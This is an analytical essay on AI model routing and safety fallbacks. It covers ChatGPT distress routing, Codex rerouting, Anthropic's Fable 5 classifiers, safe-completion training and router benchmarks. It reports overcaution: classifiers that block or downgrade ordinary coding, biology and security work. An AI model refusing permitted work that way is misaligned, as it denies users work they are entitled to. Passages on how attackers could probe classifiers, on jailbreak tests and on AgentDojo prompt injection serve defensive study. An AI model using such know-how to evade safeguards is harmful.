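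OpenAI had planned notices for all its Codex products, with a link to its trusted access programme, according to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. It started rerouting requests before the notices were ready. That is more forgivable than deliberately hiding the change, but it left the subscriber reading logs that afternoon just as uninformed. Companies also learn less when they switch models silently, because complaints about wrong decisions are one of the few ways they can find harmless requests that their own tests missed.

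Every model already has invisible limits, as a defender of the hidden safeguard might point out. Developers train models to avoid some subjects and soften others, and users aren't told when that training shapes an answer. But those limits are much easier to detect than Anthropic's safeguard. Training usually affects everyone who asks the same question, so outsiders can discover the limit by testing and publish what they find. Anthropic's safeguard depended on a judgement about each request, and was designed so that the person asking couldn't tell a limited answer from a full one.

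Later evidence also weakens the claim that a visible safeguard has to catch far more harmless work. In June, Anthropic warned that the change might bring more false positives while it refined its classifiers. By September, according to Anthropic, frontier model development, biology and distillation were among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. The company gives no figures, and the lowest of several rates could still be high. Even so, Anthropic seems to have built a visible classifier that compares well with its others in about three months. Its argument for secrecy therefore looks like a better reason for a short delay than for hiding a safeguard permanently.

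### Notices, labels and the pause setting

Anthropic's apps now mark every fallback with a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Anthropic applies the same rule to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and states that "All fallbacks are transparent". The label stays with the answer, so users can still see which model wrote it if the notice scrolls out of sight in a long conversation.

Users can also refuse the substitute model by turning off a setting called "Switch models when a message is flagged", which is on by default. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and retry the original model or send the same message to a weaker one. The setting works in Claude's web, mobile and desktop apps and in tools such as Claude Code. Turning it off doesn't make Fable 5 answer a request that its classifiers have blocked.

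The pause is most useful to someone running a test or a long coding task, because mixing two models' work may be worse for them than an interruption. They have to know about the setting beforehand, though, or the first switch will happen without their consent.

The table compares these arrangements with the earlier ones.

| System | Could users see that the answer had changed? | What could they learn about the reason? | Could they decline? |
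|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's emotional routing, September 2025 | Only by asking | The general subject, from OpenAI's statements | No |
| Codex rerouting, February 2026 | At first, only in a test version of the command-line tool or in logs | Suspected hacking | Only by joining trusted access |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard, June 2026 | No | The general subject, from the system card | No |
| Fable and newer Opus models in Claude's apps, late 2026 | Yes, from a notice and a label | The list of restricted subjects on the help pages | Yes, by choosing a pause |
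| The same models through the API, late 2026 | Yes, from the response | The category of the refusal | Yes; no second model answers unless the developer has arranged it |

### Revealing a switch without revealing its trigger

The argument about probing doesn't distinguish between telling users that a different model answered and telling them what triggered the classifier, which might be a subject, a sentence in an attached file or a score just above the threshold. Evaluators mainly need to know that the model changed, so they can separate Fable 5's answers from Opus's. Paying customers who want to know what they received mainly need the same information.

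Knowing what triggered a switch helps an attacker more than knowing that a switch happened. Someone who learns only that a ten-page request was switched to another model has to find the offending part by trial and error. If the service highlighted the sentence and displayed its score, the attacker could rewrite that sentence until the score fell. A developer can therefore announce every switch and still keep its thresholds and training examples secret.

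Harmless users want to know what triggered a block too, and not knowing can be frustrating. The classifiers also read files and search results, so a user may have no idea what caused the block, and editing the message won't help much if the problem is a web page that Claude found by itself. Naming the broad category, as the API does, is a reasonable compromise. A programmer can then see that the block concerned biology, say, rather than hacking, which is enough to recognise an obvious mistake and report it.

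Even knowing only that a switch happened helps an attacker, but a developer can make each attempt more expensive. When a classifier for biology, distillation or frontier model development blocks a request before Claude has written anything, Anthropic still charges for it, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". An attacker who tries thousands of disguised requests pays for each one that is blocked. Harmless users also pay when a classifier blocks them by mistake, which is presumably why Anthropic limits the charge to the categories where its classifiers make the fewest mistakes. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage.

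Emotional conversations need different handling, because a pause would leave someone in crisis without a reply. A notice that ChatGPT had detected distress might also feel like an accusation, particularly if the person was only writing a sad story. A small label with the model's name would avoid both problems. People could ignore it and keep talking, and anyone who wondered why ChatGPT suddenly sounded different could check it.

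## The case for one well-chosen model

A router adds its own mistakes to those of the models behind it. It can send a sad short story to a model meant for people in crisis, or an easy question to a model that takes minutes to answer. Sceptics of routing would rather put the effort into the default model. If that model answers harmless requests fully and risky ones carefully, a second model adds little. With only one model, users also always know which one they are talking to.

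The value of a router depends on how much worse the default model is than the model the router switches to. Suppose a reasoning model responds acceptably in 95% of difficult conversations about mental health, and a router detects 80% of those conversations. If the default model responds acceptably in 30% of them, the router raises that share by 0.8 × 65 = 52 percentage points. If the default model improves to 93%, the router adds only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points, but it still misroutes as many ordinary conversations as before.

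### Safe completions

OpenAI tried to improve the models themselves with a method it calls safe completions, which it used for GPT-5. Earlier models such as o3 had learned to either comply or refuse, depending largely on the intent a request seemed to show. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how easily this fails. They asked o3 twice for details of a circuit that remotely ignites a pyrogen, a material used in fireworks. It gave a full answer with a list of parts when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused when the request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although the information would have been equally dangerous.

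Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request. The model learns to answer harmless questions in full, and to answer restricted ones in general terms, without the details someone would need to act on them. If even a general answer would be unsafe, the model refuses, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives. In the last stage of training, the model produces many answers and receives a reward for each:

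reward = helpfulness × safety.

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A complete set of instructions for the firing circuit might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that refers the user to a licensed professional might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. The result depends heavily on the safety grader. If the grader gave a fully helpful but borderline answer 0.7 for safety, the reward would be 0.7, and the model would learn to give that answer instead.

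For the user, a safe completion resembles a fallback, because both replace a refusal with a limited answer. But with a safe completion, the same model writes the limited answer and the full one, so there is no switch to disclose. A user still can't always tell whether a vague answer was deliberately limited or the best the model could do.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and another AI model graded the answers. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly harmless or clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policies rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. The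 reviewers found it more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%.

The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning model were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the method may not account for the whole gap.

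These results are good evidence that safe completions are better than blunt refusals, but weaker evidence that a single model is enough, because Yuan and colleagues compared two ways of training a model and didn't test either against a router. OpenAI also didn't rely on the training alone. At launch, it treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High capability in biology and chemistry and added the further safeguards that this classification requires. The fast model, which answered most questions, handled requests about crime better than GPT-4o did, but did worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation.

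### Whether the default model caught up on distress

Less than a week after OpenAI began testing its router for emotional conversations, it updated the default model on 3 October 2025 to handle them better, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compares the updated GPT-5 Instant with the version of 15 August. Each score is the percentage of answers in which an AI grader found nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow.

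| Test | 15 August | 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (signs of delusions, psychosis or mania) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The gains on emotional reliance and mental health are very large, partly because OpenAI built those two tests from cases that its existing models were handling badly, which left much more room to improve than to get worse. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Its broader estimate is that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, which is a smaller improvement than the table shows but still a large one.

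The update may also have made the model slightly less reliable on factual questions. On SimpleQA, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%, though these changes could be noise. If they are real, they affect everyone who uses the default model, including people asking about the height of a mountain. A router can limit this trade-off to the conversations that need the updated model.

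The addendum also gives no scores for the reasoning models that the router was sending distressed people to, so it is evidence that the default model improved, but not that it caught up with them. OpenAI made that comparison in December, when it removed the GPT-5 router, including distress routing, for free users. The Decoder reports that OpenAI justified the removal by pointing to GPT-5.2 Instant's scores, which were similar to or higher than those of reasoning models on most safety benchmarks, including mental health and emotional reliance. If those scores are a fair guide, the router would have been making distressed people wait longer for an answer that was no better.

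Older figures support the same conclusion. At GPT-5's launch, OpenAI measured how much each model flattered users and gave in to them, on a scale where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040. Moving from GPT-4o to the fast model therefore gave users almost 90% of the improvement available from moving to the reasoning model, and replacing GPT-4o didn't require a router.

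OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, and it had other reasons to drop the router. It also kept safety switching for paying subscribers, even after retiring GPT-4o, so it presumably thinks the switching still helps some people.

### The best fixed model

Researchers usually judge a router against the best fixed model, the single model that would do best if it answered every request. If a router can't beat that model on quality or cost, the operator might as well use the model for everything.

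The best fixed model is hard to identify because a model can win a test by chance. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 20% of requests in the long run. On a test of 100 requests, one might give 17 harmful answers and the other 22. A researcher who picks the winner from those results will report that the best fixed model has a 17% rate of harm, but an operator who installs it will get 20%. A router with a true rate of 18% would seem worse than the fixed model, although it is better than either model the operator could have chosen.

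The problem gets worse with more models, because the top score among 40 models usually gets a bigger boost from luck than the top score among two. Mathematically, the average of the highest score is at least as high as the highest average score. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, work out how to correct for this when the measure is accuracy.

Hindsight also helps when the requests change. One model may be best at refusing to help hackers and another at refusing to reproduce copyrighted books. If the operator has seen only hacking requests and the test consists of copyright requests, the operator will probably pick the first model, while a researcher with the test results will pick the second.

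### *False Floors*

In *False Floors*, an October preprint, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured how much this matters for safety. They used published results from 44 models that each answered the same 393 harmful requests. Two AI judges had graded every answer, and Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either judge did.

The requests fell into seven categories, which Bhatti and Vaddina divided into five groups. They trained the router on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. Each test therefore used kinds of request that weren't in the training data, which a safety router often has to handle. The router used the words of a request to estimate how likely each model was to give a harmful answer, then chose the model with the lowest estimate.

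The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers. For the smaller pools, Bhatti and Vaddina drew 200 sets of models at random.

| Models to choose from | Best fixed model, chosen with hindsight | Best fixed model, chosen on the training groups | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

With two models, the router scores 3.6 points worse than the model chosen with hindsight, but 0.7 points better than the one an operator could have chosen. With all 44, choosing with hindsight gives a perfect score, because in each test group at least one model gave no harmful answers. The hindsight figures are a "false floor", a level of harm that no operator could reach by choosing a model in advance. They are also generous because they allow a different model for each group. If one model must be used for the whole test, the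 advantage of hindsight over the operator's choice shrinks to between 2.2 and 8.4 points, depending on the number of models.

The router no longer looks harmful under the fairer comparison, but the results give little support to routing. In 82% to 91% of the smaller trials, the router sent every request in the test group to the same model that the operator would have chosen. One setting controls how much the router relies on the individual request and how much on each model's average record, and tuning it on the training groups made the router ignore the request almost completely. With two models, 98% of the router's average gain came from choosing a better fixed model rather than from matching requests to models. This supports the sceptics, because an operator could choose a single model with the same care and do without the router.

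The router did much better on familiar kinds of request. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the 393 requests at random, so that every category could appear in training, the router beat even the hindsight choice by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Hindsight then added only 0.3 points with two models. A safety router may therefore help against known types of misuse but be nearly useless against new ones.

The size of the hindsight effect depends a lot on this set of requests. About a quarter of them concern copyright, and without those, the extra advantage that hindsight gains from new categories falls from 4.1 points to 1.1. Bhatti and Vaddina also checked six other collections of safety tests. By the standard they had set in advance, the effect was clear on three of the seven collections, and it was large only on this one.

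They found that routing could help even less with agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In AgentDojo, a set of such tasks, the material an agent reads as it works contains hidden malicious instructions. A router that picks a model at the start must choose before the agent reaches those instructions. Even a router that always picked a model that would resist them would have reduced harm by only one or two points, because one model in the collection already resisted almost all the attacks. Bhatti and Vaddina acknowledge that this is weak evidence about cases in which every model has serious weaknesses and the weaknesses differ.

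Their results should also worry anyone who wants to rely on one model. The model with the lowest harm of the 44 refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. If the median model refused 5% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, that model would refuse about 8%. A service that used only that model would expose every user to the higher refusal rate, whatever they asked about. A well-chosen model is therefore unlikely to be the one that gives the fewest harmful answers.

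A model's own judgement can also be manipulated. In another set of agent tests, GPT-5.4 pointed out malicious instructions in 22.6% of cases. When an attacker chose the wording that worked best against that model, the rate fell to 3.0%. The other models' rates didn't fall, but they were already at or near zero.

### How much routing improves ordinary answers

Studies of ordinary questions find larger gains from routing, though still far below what seems possible. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods on 21 sets of questions and tasks, using 33 models. Among large commercial and open models, GPT-5 was the best single model. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost.

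Several routers failed to beat GPT-5. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, although it chose from a different set of models that the researchers couldn't control. Routers did particularly badly when few models could answer correctly. In a separate test with 20 small models, two of the leading routers found a correct model for only about a quarter of the 410 questions that at most three models got right.

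Li and colleagues chose their best fixed model with hindsight, but this probably didn't distort the result much. Bhatti and Vaddina rechecked the published data and found that hindsight gave no advantage with the full set of 20 small models. Li and colleagues also report each router's gain at its highest-scoring setting, which gives the routers a similar advantage.

Comparing a single model with a perfect router, which picks a correct model whenever there is one, can overstate the possible gains from routing. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small open models on a sample of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The best single model got 60.7% right, and a perfect router would have scored 91.3%. But if eight models guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 90% of the time. Much of the gap may therefore be luck that no router could predict. The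 best real router gained 2.3 points on these questions, and across four tests the best routers closed 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap. After allowing for the number of methods they had tried, Shihab and colleagues couldn't rule out that none of them truly beat the best single model.

A simple rule may capture most of the available gain from routing. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the same 294 questions in English, Korean and Hindi. The best single model answered 245 correctly at a cost of $7.69. A fixed table that assigned models to kinds of question in advance got 262 right for $3.33. The table needed no trained router, only a way to tell a coding question from a mathematics question. Many products already make this distinction by offering a separate coding tool.

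Lee built and tested the table on the same questions, so it has the same advantage of hindsight as a fixed model picked using the test questions. When Lee reran everything with identical settings, about 5% of the individual results changed. Five models came out best under different ways of scoring, by small margins. An operator who wants a single model may therefore have several equally good candidates, and can choose among them on price or on how often they refuse harmless requests.

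The strongest evidence for routing comes from *LLMRouter* (2026), which reports that trained routers did 14.6% better than the strongest fixed model. When budgets were tight, simple routers did better than elaborate ones. The tests covered images, video and time-series predictions as well as text. Models probably differ more across such varied work than they do on exam questions, which gives a router more room to improve on a single model. A company whose users do many kinds of work therefore has a better reason to route than one whose users mostly ask for text.

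### Unwilling models and unable ones

The 44 models in *False Floors* differ mainly in how willing they are to answer harmful requests, and the router tried to find the one most likely to refuse. Anthropic's fallback for hacking depends instead on a difference in ability. Opus 4.8 is a useful substitute for Fable 5 because it is much worse at writing exploits, even when it tries.

Models can rank in opposite orders on these two kinds of safety. Suppose attackers make 1,000 requests for working exploits. The strong model has excellent safety training and complies with 30, while the weaker model is easier to persuade and complies with 100. If the two models then succeed as often as Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did in Anthropic's Firefox test (88.4% and 8.8%), the strong model produces about 27 working exploits and the weaker one about 9. A test that counts harmful answers would rate the weaker model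 as more than three times as dangerous, even though it produced about a third as many working exploits.

*False Floors* is therefore weak evidence against fallbacks for hacking or biology, where the concern is what a model can do. It is more relevant to subjects in which almost any model can do harm, such as writing threats or encouraging a delusion. The sceptics' case is strongest on these subjects, because a weaker model offers no protection and a better-behaved one could become the default.

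Safe completions have the opposite weakness. A model trained this way still has all its dangerous knowledge, so an attacker who gets past the training gets the strong model's full help. With a fallback, an attacker has to get past the classifier as well, or settle for the weaker model. How much protection this adds depends on whether the same tricks defeat both the classifier and the training.

A fair comparison would start with one strong model that has had the best available safety training, and test it in three arrangements:

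- the strong model answers everything;
- a classifier blocks suspicious requests, and the strong model answers the rest;
- the same classifier sends suspicious requests to a weaker model instead.

Comparing the first two arrangements would measure the value of the classifier, and comparing the last two would measure the value of the weaker model. Each arrangement should face the same harmless users, and attackers who have equal time and money and can adapt to its defences. The researchers should tune each arrangement on some kinds of misuse and test it on others, as Bhatti and Vaddina did.

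They should also count answers that would enable harm, rather than answers that only look harmful. For hacking, they can run the exploit to see whether it works. For biology, they would need experts to judge how far an answer would advance a dangerous project, since nobody should carry it out. Finally, they should adjust the three arrangements until harmless users lose the same amount from refusals, delays and weaker answers, then compare the harm that remains. Otherwise, an arrangement could look safer just because it refuses more.

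Only a developer could run this experiment on a model like Fable 5, because it requires control over the model's safeguards. Outside researchers could run a smaller version with open models. The test for distress would be much simpler. OpenAI could give the same conversations to its default model and its reasoning model, and ask clinicians to judge the replies without knowing which model produced them.

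## How often routers misjudge requests, and who bears the cost

Until someone runs comparisons like those, the best evidence about routers' mistakes comes from routers already in use. Companies publish a few reassuring percentages, and users publish complaints. Often both are accurate, though they can seem to conflict, because companies and users count different things.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

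Imagine a service that receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 99,990 | 100,980 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 100,980 flags, or about 1%, are right, even though the classifier handles 99% of harmless requests correctly.

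Catching the last 10 harmful requests would barely change the share of flags that are right. But if the classifier wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless requests instead of 1%, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and roughly half of its flags would be right.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares detecting unsafe conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The paper says that useful recall, the share of unsafe conversations the system detects, requires tolerating some false positives, which lower precision, the share of flags that are right.

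### Requests, sessions and accounts

A low error rate per request can still affect many people over a long session. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 requests is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

In a chat of 10 requests, the chance that the classifier misjudges at least one is 1%. A programmer whose AI agent makes hundreds of requests in an afternoon is more likely to run into a mistake, and so will have a much worse opinion of the classifier than someone who asks for a few recipes.

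This calculation assumes that errors occur at random. Real errors probably cluster, because one awkward file can trigger the classifier repeatedly while other projects never do. As a result, fewer sessions have false alarms, but each affected session has more of them.

A rate per session is also hard to convert into a rate per request. If 5% of sessions contain a flag, that could mean the classifier flags 0.5% of requests when sessions have 10 requests each, or less than 0.03% when they have 200.

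Errors fall on fewer users when a service checks whole accounts instead of individual requests. A company that wrongly downgrades one account in 1,000 affects about 0.1% of its traffic, the same share as an error rate of 0.1% per request, but the owner of that account loses the better model for everything.

### Fable 5 from June to July 2026

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic. This figure includes every session with a fallback, whether or not the request was harmful, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm. If harmful requests are rare, the actual share was probably not far below it.

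If a group accounted for 2% of sessions and every one of those sessions triggered a fallback, the group would add only two percentage points to the average fallback rate. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench evaluation, 20.9% of trials hit a safety refusal, more than four times the average for sessions.

Some of the flagged questions were very simple. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?", put to Fable 5 the day after launch, was downgraded to another model. A day later, Fable 5 answered it normally. The downgrade was a false positive, but it wasn't clearly a routing error, because Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, and the classifier may have been applying that broad rule correctly.

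On 1 July, Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity classifier. The company acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often.

The benchmark project BridgeMind reran its coding tests the next day, according to the blog rentierdigital. Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, and its score for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) from 73.6 to 38.4. On 9 of 12 TypeScript debugging tasks, the service switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. BridgeMind scored those tasks zero because Fable 5 hadn't finished them.

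These scores exaggerate the loss to users, who would have received Opus's work rather than nothing. Twelve tasks are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were typical of debugging, the true share of switched tasks could plausibly lie between 47% and 91%. The blog's account is incomplete, because three perfect scores and nine zeros would average 25, slightly less than the reported 25.9.

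AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that the score on a second benchmark, Apex Sway, fell by only about 10 points from its June result. Scores dropped most on tasks in observability, the monitoring of running software, and less on tasks that involved connecting different systems. The July classifier evidently interfered with some kinds of ordinary programming more than others.

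The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that any such test run without the classifiers measures a product the public can't use, while scores from tests run with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers. BridgeMind's result is therefore evidence about Fable 5 in the first days of July, and may be a poor guide to it by the autumn.

### The August biology rewrite

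Anthropic trains its biology classifier using a constitution, its term for a set of written rules about what to block and allow. Over several weeks in the summer, Anthropic rewrote those rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data based on the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful requests and dual-use research.

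Anthropic introduced the new classifier in its own apps and API on 6 August, and a rollout to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services was to follow. For a time, a student's question might have reached Fable 5 through Claude's website but fallen back to another model through one of those services.

Anthropic measured an 85% fall in biology-related fallbacks, which leaves about 15 for every 100 before the change. Some of those 15 involve subjects that Anthropic still means to restrict, such as virology and molecular design, and others are false alarms. The company doesn't say how many are of each kind.

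Much of the improvement may have been easy because the original rule was so broad. For example, once Anthropic decided to allow questions about blood tests, fallbacks on those questions could disappear even if the classifier got no better at recognising dangerous biology.

The 85% figure also doesn't show whether more of the dangerous requests now get through. A developer can reduce fallbacks by training the classifier to make finer distinctions, or simply by raising its threshold. Anthropic says its classifier has become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. An outsider could check this by running the old and new versions on the same dangerous requests, but Anthropic's announcement gives no results from such a test.

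### Programmers flagged by OpenAI

OpenAI's account of its February 2026 rerouting is even less precise. On its page about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it expected a "very small portion of traffic" to be affected. It acknowledged that the system might occasionally flag legitimate security work or work unrelated to security. It didn't publish an error rate or the number of accounts it had downgraded.

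At that point OpenAI was mostly checking accounts rather than single requests, so a small share of traffic could still include everything some people sent. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* that "false triggers about cybersecurity" were locking people out. Joining trusted access may not always have solved the problem. A follow-up comment in *Ask HN* (2026), the thread about GPT-5.2 appearing in a subscriber's logs, seems to report that the rerouting returned even after verification.

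The complaints continued with later models. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan collected reports that programmers had filed on Codex's public code repository. One programmer was tidying up a user interface in April, with no prompts about security. Another was entering a machine learning competition, and a third was working on a video downloader that used the programmer's own browser cookies. OpenAI staff thanked the first programmer and said the report would help them tune the classifier.

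A July article by Vaughan (2026) also reports errors affecting system administrators, people maintaining code on their own computers, and a defensive security worker who found the Codex app "operationally unusable" with GPT-5.6. Vaughan concludes that the errors disproportionately affect people whose legitimate work involves security vocabulary.

That explanation is plausible, but the reports can't show how common the errors are. They come only from people who notice a flag and know where to complain, and readers have to take their word that the work was harmless. The reports are better evidence of which kinds of work get flagged.

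Some users can't tell which request caused a warning. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a subscriber asked which request had triggered the warning and which policy it had broken, because the email hadn't said. Without that information, the subscriber couldn't avoid another warning or explain why this one was wrong.

An error can also affect people who did nothing to cause it. A business using OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models through the API can send an identifier for each of its end users. If it doesn't, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation when its traffic looks suspicious. If it does, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. The restriction lasts seven days unless the customer successfully appeals to support.

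### How rare distress is

OpenAI has published the estimates needed to do this arithmetic for conversations about distress. The table gives its October 2025 figures for ChatGPT. A user or message can appear in more than one row.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15%, counting explicit signs only | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
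| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so even these small shares represented many people. Çelebi (2025) noted in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* that over a million people a week were having conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The share of messages matters more for routing because, according to the statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, ChatGPT decides message by message. Messages with signs of psychosis or mania are as rare as the harmful requests in the opening example, so if a detector were as accurate as the one in that example, about 1% of its flags would be correct. For suicidal thoughts or intent, it would catch 4,950 of 5,000 such messages and wrongly flag 99,950 others, so about 5% of its flags would be correct.

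The estimates also limit how precise any distress router can be. The three kinds of message together make up at most 0.09% of the total. If ChatGPT switched models on 1% of messages, at least 91% of the switches would involve none of these signs, however good the detector was. Some of those switches might still be intended, since the router also covered sensitive topics in general.

Twenty false alarms for each correct flag could still be worthwhile, because failing to recognise a suicidal person may lead to a death, while an unnecessary switch usually means a slower or stiffer reply. But this depends on the second model responding better, and OpenAI's later tests gave reason to doubt that it still did.

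The relevant messages are rare, which makes them hard to detect and makes OpenAI's estimates uncertain. If its measuring system had wrongly counted one ordinary message in 10,000, that error alone would have produced the 0.01% figure for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the numbers it reports, and that its estimates may change substantially.

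### Why missed requests are harder to count

A person wrongly sent to a weaker model may complain, but a person who gets help with a crime won't. The developer can also check a sample of flagged requests and soon learn how many were harmless. In the opening example, about 990 of 1,000 flags would be false alarms, so even a small sample would reveal the problem.

The 10 missed requests are among 9.9 million others. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any, and would need to read nearly a million to expect to find one. The reviewer might also fail to recognise a missed request, since anything that got past the classifier may well look innocent.

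Developers therefore rely mainly on tests with requests they already know to be harmful. Anthropic has published several results for Fable 5:

- Its safeguards missed 0.7% of attempts on ExploitBench.
- The July classifier blocked the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported in more than 99% of cases.
- An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single-message requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits or evading defences, even when the partner added one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks.
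- A public bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, in over 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

These results suggest that the safeguards are strong, but none of them measures the share of harmful requests that Fable 5 misses in ordinary use. Real attackers can choose methods that weren't in the tests. Finding no successes is also weaker evidence when there were few attempts. With no successes in 300 attempts, for example, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, and Anthropic didn't say in its launch post how many requests the partner sent.

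Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and can find some misses by reviewing it later. A count of the misuse found this way would be useful but only a minimum, because the cleverest attackers might escape the later review too.

Distress is also hard to detect because a message can be harmless on its own and alarming in context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that build up over a long conversation or across several separate ones. Someone might mention despair on Monday and ask an ordinary-sounding question about medicines on Thursday. A check that read only Thursday's message would miss the connection, as would a reviewer who later read only that message.

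OpenAI addresses this by having a model write short notes about earlier safety concerns, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses in later conversations if they become relevant. In difficult test cases spread across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Those tests measured replies rather than detection, and OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell from them how many cases ChatGPT still misses. The notes, which scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, can also be wrong, and a mistaken note could turn one false alarm into several.

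### Who pays for the mistakes

Routing mistakes most often affect security workers and biologists, as Anthropic warns them. Someone who needs help with security but not the strongest model may do better with Opus 5, which falls back to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

People running long tasks lose more from each mistake. Because Claude's apps stay on Opus after a fallback, a programmer who has left an agent working may not notice the switch for hours. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, sessions of 200 requests and nobody switching back, the fallback model would answer about 9% of all requests, more than 90 times the false alarm rate.

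Switching models partway through a session can also leave work that neither model would have produced alone. Opus has to continue from Fable 5's partly finished plan, and someone who later finds a fault may struggle to tell which model introduced it. Vaughan warns companies with compliance rules that their records should allow for sessions running on a model other than the one they configured.

Agents also cause more false alarms because they read a lot of text their users didn't write. For example, an agent asked to update a project's documentation might have to open a folder of old security reports the user doesn't know about.

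Some customers also pay for blocked requests. Anthropic charges by the token, a fragment of a word that models read or write, and the charge for a blocked request depends on its subject and when the block happens. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The table shows the charge at those prices for a request with 100,000 input tokens, without any discount for text the service has already processed.

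| When the classifier blocks the request | Cybersecurity | Biology, distillation or frontier model development |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | Nothing | $1.00 |
| After 2,000 tokens of the answer | $1.10 | $1.10 |

If a second model then answers, Anthropic charges for that answer separately, minus a credit towards the cost of rereading the conversation. A single block costs little, but an automated system that keeps resending a large file could run up a substantial bill before anyone notices.

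Anthropic charges for early blocks only in the categories with the lowest false positive rates, but most of the people it charges may still not be attackers. When harmful requests are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the false positive rate is far below 1%. In biology, Anthropic also intends to block some legitimate researchers' requests, so it wouldn't count those blocks as mistakes, but the researchers are still charged.

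### Whether waiting would have been better

In response to these complaints, Anthropic estimates that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. At launch, the company said it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

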